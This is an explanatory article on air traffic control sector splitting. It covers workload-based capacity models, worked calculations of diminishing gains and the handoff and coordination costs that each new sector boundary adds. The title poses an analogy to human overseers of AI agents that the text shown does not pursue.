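# Why splitting air traffic control sectors adds less capacity each time, and whether the same holds for human overseers of AI agents

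## How airspace is divided and how a sector's capacity is measured

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in an orderly way. No one person could watch every aircraft over a country, so area control centres, which handle flights in the climb, the cruise and the early descent, divide their airspace into blocks called sectors and assign a small team of controllers to each. When traffic grows, a centre can split a busy sector and bring in a second team. The airspace can then take more traffic, though normally less than twice as much, and each further split tends to add less than the one before. Organisations that put people in charge of AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence) face a similar question about whether the hundredth overseer adds as much supervision as the first.

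### Sectors and their teams

Two people normally work a sector, according to *The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. The executive controller talks to the pilots and gives them instructions, while the planner works out solutions in advance and calls neighbouring sectors. *Part 2. Air Route Traffic Control Centers*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a similar arrangement, in which the sector is the basic unit and has one radar controller and one radar associate. The team repeatedly scans the traffic, plans and acts. A glance at one aircraft takes a second or two, and controllers try not to leave any aircraft unwatched for more than a minute. This recurring work continues for as long as an aircraft is in the sector, whether or not anything happens to it.

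Centres build their sectors from fixed blocks of airspace called elementary sectors, the smallest blocks that can be opened as sectors of their own. *Occupancy Peak Estimation from Sector Geometry* describes how centres combine some of these into larger control sectors and change the configuration over the day. One team may run several elementary sectors as a single block in quiet hours, until the centre separates them for busy hours and merges them again once traffic drops. In *Towards Simplified Optimal Sector Splitting*, Sedov, Polishchuk and Josefsson (2017) treat this routine as the established response to a mismatch between demand and capacity.

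Splitting a sector takes some work. SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* describes a procedure in which a supervisor decides to open a sector when, for example, expected traffic exceeds 90% of capacity. The incoming controllers check their equipment, inform the neighbouring sectors and get a briefing from the existing team on conflicts, weather and pilots' requests. They then take control of their share of the aircraft, whose pilots have to change radio frequency. This work falls on a team that is about to become very busy, so centres usually open the new sector 10 to 20 minutes before the peak. They also avoid merging sectors that they might have to reopen within 30 or 40 minutes.

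### One flight through two sectors

*EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, by Russo, lists the tasks controllers perform for a single flight. EUROCONTROL is the European organisation that coordinates air traffic management between states. The example is flight EZY770N, an Airbus A319 from Athens to Milan, which crosses a South Sector and then a West Sector between 08:30 and 09:16. Each sector's team processes the flight's data, searches for conflicts, takes the pilot's first call and, near the boundary, makes the last call. The West team also clears the aircraft to descend from about 38,000 to 34,000 feet and verifies the new level. The two teams perform ten tasks in total, four of which would be unnecessary if one team ran both sectors.

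At the boundary, the South team hands the flight off to the West team, which becomes responsible for it. Much of this is now automatic. *Airspace Capacity* (2025), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, the UN's aviation agency), records a workshop at which Vern Payne, answering for the FAA, described how a climbing aircraft is handed off from a low sector to a high one. The lower controller enters the new altitude, climbs the aircraft to the top of the sector and starts an electronic handoff. The upper controller accepts it, the pilot changes frequency and the climb continues. Coordination is the exchange in which teams agree how an aircraft will cross their boundary. For instance, if the South team wanted to send EZY770N on a short cut through the West Sector, it would first have to agree this with the West team.

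A conflict is a predicted loss of the required distance between two aircraft. Under radar surveillance, that distance is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally, or 1,000 feet vertically at most cruising levels, so the West team must look for other traffic at every level through which EZY770N will descend. A sector's transit time is the average number of minutes that flights spend in it, and its occupancy is the number of aircraft in it at a given moment.

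### Entries, occupancy and workload

Sector capacity is the most traffic that a team can safely handle, and SKYbrary's *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* (2025) lists three ways to express it. The simplest is the number of aircraft that may enter in an hour. This entry count needs little more than flight plans, but it doesn't show whether flights arrive close together. Suppose a sector may take 40 aircraft an hour, and 31 enter in one hour and 30 in the next. Both hours are under the limit, but if most of those flights arrive around the turn of the hour, the team is overloaded for a while and nearly idle before and after. An entry count also counts a flight that crosses a corner of the sector for one minute the same as one that stays for twenty.

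Occupancy limits, such as the FAA's Monitor Alert values, which warn of a possible overload, deal with the bunching. But they still count all aircraft equally. In SKYbrary's example, four aircraft climbing and descending through each other's levels demand more of a controller than eight in level cruise. Centres compensate with a margin, for example by allowing 20 aircraft when most are overflying and 14 when many are arriving or departing.

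*Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) gives the flow through a sector, or entries per hour, as its occupancy divided by its transit time. A sector that holds 15 aircraft, each for 10 minutes, passes 90 an hour. If each aircraft stayed only 5 minutes, the same occupancy would mean 180 an hour, and 180 first calls and handoffs.

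The third measure is based directly on the controller's time. Welch and colleagues define the workload intensity of a type of task as the fraction of the team's time it takes, which is the average time per task multiplied by how often the task arises. A sector's capacity is the amount of traffic that brings the total for all tasks to a safe limit. SKYbrary puts that limit at 40 to 45 minutes of work in an hour. The limit is the same for every sector, but the amount of traffic permitted varies.

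The controller's time limits a sector's capacity, because the required distances between aircraft leave room for far more traffic than a controller can handle. The most common volume for an American en route sector is 10,000 cubic nautical miles, and the average capacity in Welch and colleagues' model is about 18 aircraft. More than two thousand motionless aircraft would fit into that volume at the minimum spacing, over a hundred times as many. No real sector could come near that figure, because aircraft move and those on crossing paths approach each other fast. Welch (2015) calls controller workload the main determinant of en route capacity. The FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity* reports that, in operational experience, workload has been a safer basis for capacity limits than geometry and aircraft performance.

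*En Route Sector Capacity Model* uses a sector's geometry to calculate capacity for planning, based on entry points, routes and flight levels. Near airports, where aircraft converge on a few runways, geometry can limit capacity more tightly than workload does. An ICAO paper on the terminal airspace around Cancún describes a method that calculates one limit from flight times and speeds, compares it with the workload limit, and takes the lower as the declared capacity. At Cancún, the limit based on flight times and speeds was lower. The rule that workload determines capacity is therefore safest for busy en route sectors.

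### From simulated traffic to a capacity figure

EUROCONTROL converts workload into capacity with CAPAN, the ATC Capacity Analyser. An analyst feeds a day's flight plans, the sector boundaries and tables of aircraft performance into a fast-time simulator, which runs through the 24 hours of flights without a human controller. Whenever a simulated flight would need attention, such as when it enters a sector or comes into conflict with another aircraft, the simulator assigns the matching tasks to the executive, the planner or both. Each task has a fixed duration in seconds. At least two working controllers from each centre check the routes, the tasks and the rules for resolving conflicts, because adding up task times doesn't account for a controller's judgement.

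The workload for each hour is the sum of the seconds. CAPAN treats a sector as full when either controller's workload reaches 70% of the hour, or 42 minutes. The remaining 30% is for what the simulator cannot tie to an event, mainly general screen monitoring and recovery time. EUROCONTROL chose 70% by tuning the early CAPAN studies alongside simulations with real controllers, so the figure may not suit a different list of tasks.

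One day's traffic may be unusually easy or awkward, so the analyst repeats the simulation with random changes to entry times and aircraft performance. ICAO's *Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport and Airspace Capacity*, a draft for Asia and the Pacific, gives 25 as the normal number of repetitions. If the sector is still too quiet to test, the analyst clones some flights. The analyst then plots workload against entries per hour and fits a curve to the points by regression. The sector's capacity is the number of entries per hour at which the curve reaches 70% workload.

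Flynn, Benkouar and Christien (2003), in *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation*, worked with a shortened version of the task list that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Workload in seconds is

W = 43F + 15L + 70C + 10P

where F is the number of flights, L the number of climbs and descents, C the number of conflicts between crossing flights, and P the number of conflicts between flights on the same or opposite tracks. Take an hour with 45 flights, 11 level changes and 6 crossing conflicts. The total is 1,935 + 165 + 420 = 2,520 seconds, which is exactly 42 minutes, and the sector is full. With no conflicts and no level changes, the same 42 minutes would stretch to 58 flights.

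Such calculations look more precise than they are. Flynn and colleagues found that the regression generally overestimates capacity, because it averages over easy and difficult hours, while the busiest hour tends to be a difficult one. They compared it with CAPAN's other procedure, which adds or removes flights until the peak hour just reaches 70%. Across 14 sectors of the Maastricht centre, the regression's estimate was higher by an average of between four and five entries an hour. For one sector the two figures were 49 and 36. In another, a workload of 50 to 55% corresponded to anything from 29 to 51 flights. This uncertainty is about as large as the gain a centre might hope for from splitting a sector, which is a reason to be wary of any single before-and-after comparison of calculated capacities.

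Other authorities use different thresholds. ICAO's draft says 70 to 80% of available time is typical but that no universal rule exists. The FAA's workload model uses 90%, or 810 seconds in every 15 minutes. When participants at the ICAO workshop asked why, Payne credited automation, which relieves American controllers of duties other than separation. That may be right, but some of the difference between 70% and 90% arises because the FAA counts scanning as a task, whereas CAPAN includes general monitoring in its 30% reserve.

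Brazil and Saudi Arabia use between 40%, where controllers have no surveillance display, and 60%, where they have one. This percentage is an "availability factor", the share of time that a controller has free for planning separation, and it enters a different formula:

N = φT / (ητ)

Here N is the number of aircraft that one controller can handle at once, φ the availability factor, T the transit time, η the number of radio exchanges per flight and τ their average length. With φ at 60%, a transit time of 12 minutes and six exchanges of 9 seconds, N is 8. The denominator includes only radio time, so the difference between the Brazilian 60% and the American 90% does not simply reflect greater caution.

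### One sector at 40, or two at 30

SKYbrary illustrates the effect of a split with invented figures. A large sector can take 40 aircraft an hour. Splitting it creates two smaller sectors that can take 30 each, or 60 in total, so the second team adds 20. The pattern is familiar enough that centres calculate a capacity for every configuration instead of relying on the sum of the elementary sectors' capacities, as SKYbrary's *Sectorisation* explains.

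The total of 60 can overstate how many flights the two sectors serve, because an entry count registers a flight once in every sector it enters. If no flight crosses the new boundary, the two sectors serve 60 different flights an hour. If every flight crosses it, they serve 30, which is fewer than the undivided sector. If half the flights cross it, they serve 40, the same as the undivided sector, because the 20 that cross are counted twice. Occupancy avoids this double counting because an aircraft is in only one sector at a time.

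Where a sector is split therefore matters a good deal. In January 2025 the FAA's Jacksonville centre divided a sector over the Gulf horizontally, at about 37,000 feet, so that a flight cruising above or below that level can stay with one team. The old sector had a 15-minute peak capacity of 21, and the new ones have 20 and 21. Declared capacity nearly doubled, but it is not the same as traffic handled. Jacksonville split a second sector on the same day, with the same figures before and after, and the FAA reports only limited use of it because of military operations and the risk of sending too much eastbound traffic onward.

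Discussions of splitting often confuse three claims that need different evidence. *Diminishing returns* means that each added team raises total capacity by less than the one before. Totals of 40, 57, 69 and 80 for one to four teams would show this. They grow with the square root of the number of teams, so they would keep rising without limit. A *ceiling* is a level that the total cannot exceed, however many teams are added. If the gains halved each time, giving 40, 60, 70 and 75, the total would never exceed 80. A *decline*, the strongest claim, means that the total falls, say from 70 to 65, because the new team reduces the others' capacity by more than it adds.

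SKYbrary's figures of 40 and 60 are compatible with diminishing returns, a ceiling or a decline. Average capacity per team drops from 40 to 30, but it would fall in all three cases, so it can't distinguish between them. Establishing diminishing returns requires comparing successive gains at the same centre, using records such as those Maastricht keeps of its open sectors. To establish a ceiling, a curve that flattens over the range a centre happens to use is not enough without an explanation of why adding another boundary would eventually cancel out all the capacity the next team brings. Evidence of a decline would have to show that the same airspace, under similar traffic, handles less with more teams at work.

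## Why halving a sector does not double its capacity

Suppose a centre cuts a full sector in half and lets as many aircraft into each half as the whole sector used to hold. Each team watches as many aircraft as the old team did, but in half the space, so conflicts arise about twice as often. If the cut runs across the flow of traffic, each aircraft also leaves after half the time, so handoffs come twice as fast. Both teams would have too much to do. The centre therefore has to allow fewer aircraft into each half than the old sector held, so total capacity less than doubles. How much less depends on how a team's time divides between watching aircraft, resolving conflicts and passing flights on.

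MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, developed a model to quantify this division. Jerry Welch and his colleagues there published several versions between 2007 and 2015, with funding from NASA and the FAA.

### From a queue to an equation

In the early 1960s the FAA had more than 380 en route sectors and wanted fewer, larger ones. Arad, Golden and colleagues (1963), in *Control Load, Control Capacity and Optimal Sector Design*, distinguished the routine load of passing each aircraft through a sector from the "airspace load" of keeping aircraft apart. The routine load rises with the number of aircraft divided by the time they stay. The airspace load rises with the square of the number of aircraft, because each one can conflict with all the others, and it falls as the sector's area grows. In one example, N aircraft in a low-altitude sector that takes 21 minutes to cross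 create a load of 4N + 0.26N² above a constant background. Doubling the number of aircraft from 10 to 20 raises the routine load from 40 to 80 and the airspace load from 26 to 104.

Arad and colleagues also argued that the two loads have different causes. Conflicts arise because people want to fly from place to place, and would arise however the FAA drew sector boundaries. The routine load, in their view, comes from having to keep sectors small.

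In the 1970s D. K. Schmidt modeled the controller as the server in a queue, with tasks as the customers. Waiting times in a queue depend on the fraction of time the server is busy, which has to stay well below 100% because tasks arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook queue, the average wait is four times the average time needed to perform a task when the server is busy 80% of the time, and nine times when it is busy 90% of the time.

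Schmidt's own 80% limit came from observation, though. When controllers in his simulations were busy for 80% of the available time, they reported that the sector had reached its maximum load (Welch, Andrews and colleagues, *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, 2007). *Validation of EnRoute Capacity Model with Peak Counts* (Welch, Andrews and Post, 2010) describes 80% as the level above which safety begins to degrade. That is a stronger claim, since a controller may feel fully loaded before or after the traffic becomes unsafe.

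Welch reports in *En Route Sector Capacity Model* (2015) that if he changes the percentage limit and refits the model, the estimated task times change in proportion and the model fits the traffic exactly as well as before. A limit of 70% would therefore imply shorter task times without implying smaller sectors.

Schmidt's model put all the work on a flight that had nothing to do with conflicts into one category, and it had no general way to predict how often conflicts would occur. Welch's group added a formula for the conflict rate and, in 2007, a separate term for recurring work. In the notation used here, the 2015 version is

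Nτ/T + NR + N(N + 1)B/Q = 0.8

The three terms are the workload intensities of handoffs, recurring work and conflicts, and the sector is full when they add up to 0.8.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2015 fit |
|---|---|---|
| N | Occupancy | The unknown |
| τ | Time the team spends on one flight's handoffs, in and out | 3.2 seconds |
| T | Transit time | Varies by sector |
| R | Fraction of the team's time that recurring work takes for each aircraft | 0.0283, or 17 seconds in every 600 |
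| Q | Volume of the sector | Varies by sector |
| B | Conflict constant, equal to 2dMₕMᵥ | About 4.38 cubic nautical miles |
| d | Average separation that two aircraft lose while the team resolves their conflict | 1.9 nautical miles |
| Mₕ, Mᵥ | Horizontal and vertical distances within which two aircraft count as in conflict | 7 nautical miles, 1,000 feet |

The handoff term is the flow through the sector, N/T, multiplied by the τ seconds of handoff work that each flight requires. Recurring work takes the same share of the team's time per aircraft, however long the aircraft stays. The table gives R for level flight. R is 44% higher in a sector where every aircraft changes altitude by more than 2,000 feet, because controllers must check climbing and descending aircraft more often.

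The conflict term is the fraction of the team's time spent resolving conflicts. To derive it, Welch's model can be pictured as a box around an aircraft, extending a distance Mₕ to either side and Mᵥ above and below. If the aircraft approaches others at an average closing speed V, the box sweeps through a volume of 4MₕMᵥV each hour. Multiplying this by the traffic density, N/Q, gives that aircraft's conflicts per hour. Multiplying by N and halving the result, since every conflict involves two aircraft, gives the rate for the whole sector, 2N²MₕMᵥV/Q. The conflict term is this rate times the time needed to resolve a conflict. Welch could not observe the closing speed or the resolution time, so he estimated their product, the distance d. The N² becomes N(N + 1) because N is an average. If aircraft are spread at random, the number present fluctuates, and busy moments add more conflicts than quiet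 ones remove.

The equation is quadratic in N. Writing a for B/Q and b for τ/T + R + a, the solution is

N = (√(b² + 4 × 0.8a) − b) / 2a

### What a split does to each kind of work

A new boundary affects each of the three terms differently. This is easiest to see by taking each kind of work in turn and supposing that it fills all of the team's time.

If controllers had only recurring work, capacity would be 0.8/R, or about 28 aircraft, for a sector of any size. Two half-sectors would together hold 56, so each split would double capacity.

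If only handoffs mattered, capacity would be proportional to transit time. Splitting a sector across the flow of traffic would halve the transit time and therefore each team's capacity, so the second team would add nothing. The FAA's Monitor Alert rule works roughly like this for sectors with short transit times. It allows 18 aircraft in a sector that takes 12 minutes to cross and 10 in one that takes 6 minutes, so cutting the 12-minute sector in half would raise the total from 18 to 20. Welch considers the rule a poor guide to the effects of redesigning airspace, partly because under it, handoffs account for every difference in capacity.

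If only conflicts mattered, the result would lie between these extremes. Ignoring the 1 in N + 1, the equation becomes N²B/Q = 0.8, so

N = √(0.8Q/B)

and capacity grows with the square root of volume. When a centre divides the sector into k equal parts, each part has a volume of Q/k and holds N/√k aircraft. All k parts together hold k × N/√k, which is √k × N. Two teams can handle 1.41 times the original traffic, four teams twice as much and nine teams three times as much.

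The same result follows from counting conflicts over the whole airspace. Doubling the traffic quadruples the number of conflicts per hour, regardless of where the sector boundaries are. Resolving them takes four times as much working time, and therefore four teams. In this model, the extra conflicts come from the additional traffic that the split was meant to make room for, not from the split itself.

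In 2007, Welch and colleagues presented the square-root relationship as an approximation for real sectors, where handoffs also take time. The approximation still holds with handoffs included, as long as sectors keep the same height and shape. A sector with four times the area is then twice as long, so transit time T grows with the square root of volume, as N does. N/T therefore stays constant, and handoffs take the same share of the team's time whatever the sector's size. If a centre always splits sectors across the flow of traffic, transit time falls faster than this and each split adds less capacity.

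Recurring work breaks the pattern, but in 2007 the group put it at only 2 seconds per aircraft every 5 minutes. With their values, an elongated sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles reached capacity at 16 aircraft. At that load, conflicts took about 38% of the team's time, handoffs 20% and recurring work 11%, while a fixed 10% went to chores such as setting up displays. A square sector of the same volume could hold only 13 aircraft because flights crossed it in less time.

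The first test of the square-root law was easy to pass, because a sector with little traffic would pass whatever its capacity. The group compared modelled capacities with peak traffic in 455 sectors in and around the north-eastern United States on three clear weekdays, and the peak was higher in only ten. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2008) reported in *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity* that the database they had used for the boundaries left out parts of many sectors. They also found that the search for the best values had stopped too early, and that the data fitted best with no recurring work.

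By 2015, with better data, Welch had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that recurring work takes up most of a typical team's time. Where recurring work dominates, the first split of a large sector should come much closer to doubling capacity than the square-root law suggests. The law becomes more accurate once sectors are small and crowded.

### More traffic in the same space, less per controller

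Small sectors can safely hold denser traffic than large ones. Under the square-root law, a sector a quarter of the size holds half as many aircraft, so its traffic is twice as dense. But Welch and colleagues observe that full sectors of all sizes need similar teams, so the smaller sector handles half as many aircraft per controller.

The smallest sector in the study, at 58 cubic nautical miles, had a peak of one aircraft, equivalent to 172 per 10,000 cubic nautical miles. Across all the high-altitude airspace in the study, about two million cubic nautical miles, the peak was 749 aircraft, or fewer than 4 per 10,000 cubic nautical miles. No single team could run a large sector at a density close to that of the smallest. Centres therefore use small sectors near busy airports, where they have to fit many aircraft into little space, and large ones over oceans and thinly populated regions, where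 staff would otherwise have too little to do.

Splitting sectors therefore lets a centre handle denser traffic by using more staff time, and each gain in density takes more staff time as the sectors shrink. Arad and colleagues had a financial reason to worry about this, because they calculated that more than half of the system's recurring annual cost was directly proportional to the number of sectors in operation.

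### Fitting the model to the traffic of 2007

Welch took the values in the 2015 version from traffic in 2007, then the busiest year on record in American airspace. For each of the 20 continental centres, he chose the ten busiest days and recorded the highest number of aircraft present at once in each sector on each day. This gave him 9,170 sector-days. He removed 248 from large oceanic sectors and from sectors around airports, where extra staff and special procedures allow more traffic, leaving 8,922. The removal is slightly circular because he used the model to identify these cases, dropping any peak that exceeded the modelled capacity by more than four aircraft.

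Most of the remaining counts reveal little about capacity. The median peak was 13 aircraft, and Welch attributes nearly all the counts below it to a lack of traffic. An ordinary regression would have run through the middle of the data and estimated demand. To estimate capacity, he needed the upper edge, where teams had as much traffic as they could handle.

To find it, Welch tried about 2.56 million combinations of four unknowns: the handoff time, the separation lost in a conflict, the recurring time per aircraft and the increase for climbing and descending traffic. He kept the combinations that placed at least 95% of the observed peaks below the modelled capacity, then chose the one with the smallest average gap between capacity and peak. The 95% threshold is a convention, but his conclusions about the relative size of the three kinds of work did not change when he tried 93% and 97%.

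The average gap, which Welch calls the mean error, was 5.9 aircraft. Much of it is spare capacity in sectors that had a quiet day, so it is not a margin of error in the usual sense and is more useful for comparing models. When Welch fitted a version of the FAA's rule to the same data, the gap was 6.8. The improvement from 6.8 to 5.9 is modest for a model that uses three measurements per sector instead of one.

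In the fitted model, the average American sector is full at about 17 aircraft. At that point, recurring work takes roughly five times as much of the team's time as either handoffs or conflicts.

### One sector cut into two, four and eight

The example below applies Welch's fitted values to repeated splits of an invented sector. The calculation does not appear in his report. The sector has a volume of 20,000 cubic nautical miles, and flights in level cruise take 1,200 seconds (20 minutes) to cross it. The centre always divides the airspace into equal parts by cutting across the flow of traffic, so each split reduces volume and transit time by the same factor.

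For the undivided sector, a is 4.38/20,000, or 0.000219, and b is 3.2/1,200 plus 0.0283, or 0.0312. The formula then gives an N of 22.2. As a check, with 22.2 aircraft the team spends 6% of its time on handoffs, 63% on recurring work and 11% on conflicts, which adds up to 80%.

| Sectors | Volume of each (cubic nautical miles) | Transit time of each | Aircraft in each | Total aircraft | Gain per added team |
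|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20 min | 22.2 | 22 | – |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 min | 18.9 | 38 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5 min | 15.1 | 60 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 2.5 min | 11.2 | 90 | 7.4 |

Adding teams brings diminishing returns. The second team adds capacity for nearly 16 aircraft, the third and fourth add about 11 each, and the next four add between 7 and 8 each.

Doubling the original sector's capacity would have meant handling 44 aircraft, which is between 6 and 7 more than the two halves can hold. With 22 aircraft in each half, each team would have been busy 97% of the time. If the transit time had stayed at 20 minutes, the two sectors would have held 40 aircraft. Conflicts caused by higher density therefore account for between 4 and 5 aircraft of the shortfall, and more frequent handoffs account for about 2.

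The first split multiplies the total by 1.70, the second by 1.60 and the third by 1.49, so the gains fall toward the square-root law's 1.41. They start high because recurring work takes up most of the team's time in the large sector, and a split divides that work cleanly. With eight sectors, recurring work has fallen from 63% to 32% of each team's time, and handoffs and conflicts take 24% each. A fourth split, to 16 sectors, would multiply the total by only 1.39, which is below the square-root law because the sectors would be so short that handoffs would take more time than anything else.

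Total capacity is lower when aircraft are climbing or descending, but doubling the number of sectors still less than doubles it. If every aircraft in the example were changing altitude, 1, 2, 4 and 8 sectors would hold about 17, 30, 50 and 79 aircraft in total.

### How far to trust the totals

The totals for one and two sectors are within the range of real traffic, but those for four and eight probably are not. About 113 flights an hour would cross the whole airspace with two sectors, 181 with four, and 270 with eight. At 270 an hour, each team would receive a new aircraft every 13 seconds. In an earlier fit of the model, Welch and colleagues (2013) put the highest flow through any sector at about 120 an hour. The sectors would also be too short. At 450 knots, a 20-minute crossing is 150 nautical miles, so eight equal slices would each be less than 19 miles long in the direction of flight,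 and no designer would draw them that way. The example shows how the gains shrink, but its last rows are not a forecast of what eight teams could do.

Even the plausible totals are peaks that a team could handle only briefly. On 1 July 2007 a busy New York sector held 18 aircraft for 36 seconds, which matched its modelled capacity and was three more than the FAA's alert value. In all 30 sectors of the New York centre that day, no peak above 13 aircraft lasted more than 2.2 minutes. Welch assumes that teams put off their chores during such bursts, so the 2015 version sets aside no time for chores. He describes the capacities in *En Route Sector Capacity Model* as what an experienced team could handle briefly in favourable conditions. All the totals in the table would be too high for an hour of steady traffic, and it isn't clear that they would all be too high by the same proportion.

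Because of low demand, only about a tenth of the sector-days lie near the upper edge of the data, so the modelled capacity of most sectors is extrapolated from busier ones. In the 2010 study, Welch and colleagues fitted the model to each of the 20 centres separately and found that every centre's own traffic implied a lower total capacity than the nationwide fit. Only Boston, Atlanta and Washington were close to the nationwide fit. In Seattle, the capacity of the larger sectors was typically lower by five aircraft or more. They concluded that one set of values would not fit every centre.

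The FAA's limits may also have shaped the data. Traffic managers decide how much traffic to let into a sector using the Monitor Alert rule, which normally sets a limit no higher than 18 aircraft. A large sector may have peaked at 18 because managers held aircraft back, not because the team could take no more. If so, the model underestimates the capacity of large sectors and exaggerates the gain from splitting them. Welch thinks the effect is limited, since managers can adjust the limits by three aircraft in either direction and most large sectors have little traffic.

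A more basic weakness for judging splits is that the data compare different sectors rather than the same airspace before and after a centre divided it. Small sectors tend to be near major airports, and Welch and colleagues note that skilled controllers staff most of the sectors that reach the FAA's limits. Some of the density that the model attributes to small size may be due to the controllers' skill.

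Adding up the capacities of separate sectors can also overstate how many aircraft they can hold together. Welch and colleagues added them up in 2008 for the whole of their north-eastern airspace, and called this a simplification that ignores the limits on flow through a network. A flight has to pass through every sector on its route, so the sector that can pass the fewest flights per hour limits the traffic on the whole route. Suppose that in the two-sector example all aircraft cruise level through one half and climb through the other. The level half could hold 18.9 aircraft and the climbing half 15.0, which add up to about 34. But the climbing half can pass only 90 flights an hour, against 113 for the level half, so the level half will never fill up and the two will hold about 30 aircraft between them.

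The hardest uncertainty to remove is how the work divides among the three terms. Different combinations of task times can produce almost the same capacities for existing sectors, because a longer handoff time can make up for a shorter conflict time. In the 2013 study, Welch and colleagues moved along a line of nearly equivalent solutions and found that average capacity changed by only 2%, while the time spent on conflicts fell by 34% and the time on handoffs rose by 24%. This hardly matters when predicting the capacity of an existing sector, but it matters a lot when predicting the effect of a split, which divides recurring work cleanly but leaves each team with a full set of handoffs.

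The 2013 values came from the same 9,170 sector-days that Welch used again in 2015. They include 14 seconds per flight for handoffs, compared with 3.2 in the 2015 version, and 9 seconds for recurring work, compared with 17. With the 2013 version's values and its 10% allowance for chores, the invented sector's totals are about 23, 31, 40 and 47, instead of 22, 38, 60 and 90. The two versions nearly agree on the undivided sector, but in the 2013 version the second team adds 9 aircraft instead of 16, mainly because of the longer handoff time.

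## Handoffs and coordination across the new boundary

The 2013 and 2015 versions of Welch's model give different gains from splitting a sector, mainly because they use different handoff times. Each handoff across the new boundary is work that didn't exist before the split, so the time it takes largely determines how much capacity a second team can add.

### What each team does

The MITRE Corporation, which does research for the FAA, estimated how long each step of a handoff takes an American radar controller. The Transportation Research Board's *Task Load Model* (2010), part of an outside committee's review of the FAA's staffing model, lists the results. The sending controller finds the aircraft on the display (1.5 seconds) and starts the electronic handoff (1.3 seconds). The receiving controller also finds the aircraft (1.5 seconds) and works out how to get it through the sector (6.4 seconds).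 Once the receiving controller has accepted the aircraft, the sending controller tells the pilot to change radio frequency (11.2 seconds). The pilot then calls the receiving controller. MITRE allows 9.5 seconds for the acceptance and this first call together.

That makes 14.0 seconds for the sending controller and 17.4 for the receiving one, or 31.4 in all. The controllers spend nearly 21 of those seconds mostly talking to the pilot.

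The work also extends well beyond the moment of transfer. MITRE spreads the receiving controller's share over the three minutes after the handoff, and the sending controller's share from two minutes before it to two minutes after. Both controllers are therefore working on the same aircraft for the first two minutes after the handoff. If a flight stays in a sector for less than five minutes, the controller has to start handing it off before they have finished accepting it.

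When an aircraft will be in a sector for less than two minutes and is clear of other traffic, the controller can pass it on without speaking to the pilot, who goes straight to the frequency of the sector beyond. MITRE allows 12.3 seconds for this, compared with 17.4 for an ordinary entry.

These times are rough estimates that MITRE built from standard durations for keystrokes, glances and spoken syllables. The committee objected that none came from watching controllers at work. In FAA experiments a syllable took 187 milliseconds, compared with MITRE's 150, which suggests that the radio times are too short, but the controllers and other experts MITRE consulted thought they were too long. The committee concluded that it could not know whether the times were valid. They also leave out the second controller's work, so they are better for comparing tasks than for calculating capacity.

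### When the teams have to negotiate

An ordinary handoff needs no discussion, because the aircraft arrives where and how the receiving team expects it. But suppose a thunderstorm blocks the point where EZY770N, the flight from Athens to Milan, normally passes from the South Sector to the West Sector. South's planner calls West's planner and proposes a crossing 20 miles further north. West's planner checks the traffic there and agrees on condition that the aircraft arrives 2,000 feet lower. South's planner then has to make sure that the lower level is also free on South's side before South's executive controller can give the pilot the new route and level. The ordinary handoff still has to follow. A single team in charge of both sectors would also have to find a safe route, but it could turn the aircraft without asking anyone.

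How much effort such a negotiation takes depends on where the other team sits. *User-Efficient Airspace Boundary Specification for Air Traffic Control Facilities* (2013), a MITRE paper, describes how controllers in the same building look at each other's displays or turn round and ask. Coordination between buildings is more formal. Facilities sign letters of agreement that fix routine procedures, and negotiate other restrictions by voice or data link. These negotiations usually take 5 to 30 minutes, so facilities tend to agree on one restriction, such as 20 miles between successive aircraft, and leave it in place for hours.

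Coordination is also harder when more parties are involved. Most large American approach control facilities deal with a single en route centre, and five minutes is enough to settle a problem caused by bad weather or excess demand. The airspace of three centres meets over New York's approach control facility, so such a problem needs at least a three-way call there, and five-party negotiations are common.

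When a centre splits one of its own sectors, the two new teams normally work in the same room. Coordinating across the new boundary is therefore easier than coordinating between facilities, and the delays that arise between facilities are a poor guide to the effort the split will add.

### What a split duplicates and what it moves

Controllers have to repeat some of the work on a flight in every sector it enters. They do the rest only once, and a split just determines which team does it. The table applies MITRE's times to a flight that changes level once and has one conflict, with both aircraft in the same sector.

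| Work on the flight | One team | Two teams in succession | Effect of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 17.4 s | 34.8 s | Duplicated |
| Exit | 14.0 s | 28.0 s | Duplicated |
| Change of level | 14.6 s | 14.6 s | Moved to one team |
| Conflict | 27.6 s | 27.6 s | Moved to one team |
| Total | 73.6 s | 105.0 s | |

Each of the two teams spends an average of 52.5 seconds on the flight, which is 71% of the single team's time rather than half. For a level flight without conflicts, each team spends 31.4 seconds, the same as the single team. The split then reduces each team's work only by dividing the scanning, which the table leaves out.

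An old objection to small sectors is based on this duplication. *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control* (Mogford, Guttman and colleagues, 1995), a literature review for the FAA Technical Center, reports an argument that V. D. Hopkin made in 1982. The FAA coped with growing traffic partly by making sectors smaller, and every additional sector required more coordination between controllers. Hopkin argued that this strategy defeats itself once the added coordination exceeds the reduction in other kinds of work.

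MITRE's times suggest that ordinary handoffs would not take a centre past that point. In the worst case, a level flight without conflicts, they cancel the relief from the split but don't outweigh it. A team would end up busier than before only if the new boundary also created other work, such as negotiations over unusual crossings. Hopkin's claim of a decline therefore depends on how often teams negotiate and whether they negotiate more as sectors shrink. The review reports no measurement of either.

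### How much coordination adds to complexity

Studies by and for the FAA agree that coordination makes a sector harder to run, but they differ on how much. The FAA's own worksheet for assessing en route sectors, which Mogford and colleagues reproduce, gave coordination the lowest weight. A departure scored 5 points and an arrival 4, while an en route flight scored 4 if it needed control actions and 2 if it didn't. Coordination added 1 point to any of these, which still raised the score of an en route flight that needed no control actions by half, from 2 to 3.

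In 1976, Schmidt, whose queueing model Welch's group later extended, ranked the events controllers handle by difficulty. Preventing conflicts ranked as the hardest, followed by handoffs. Other coordination between controllers ranked lower, just above pilots' requests.

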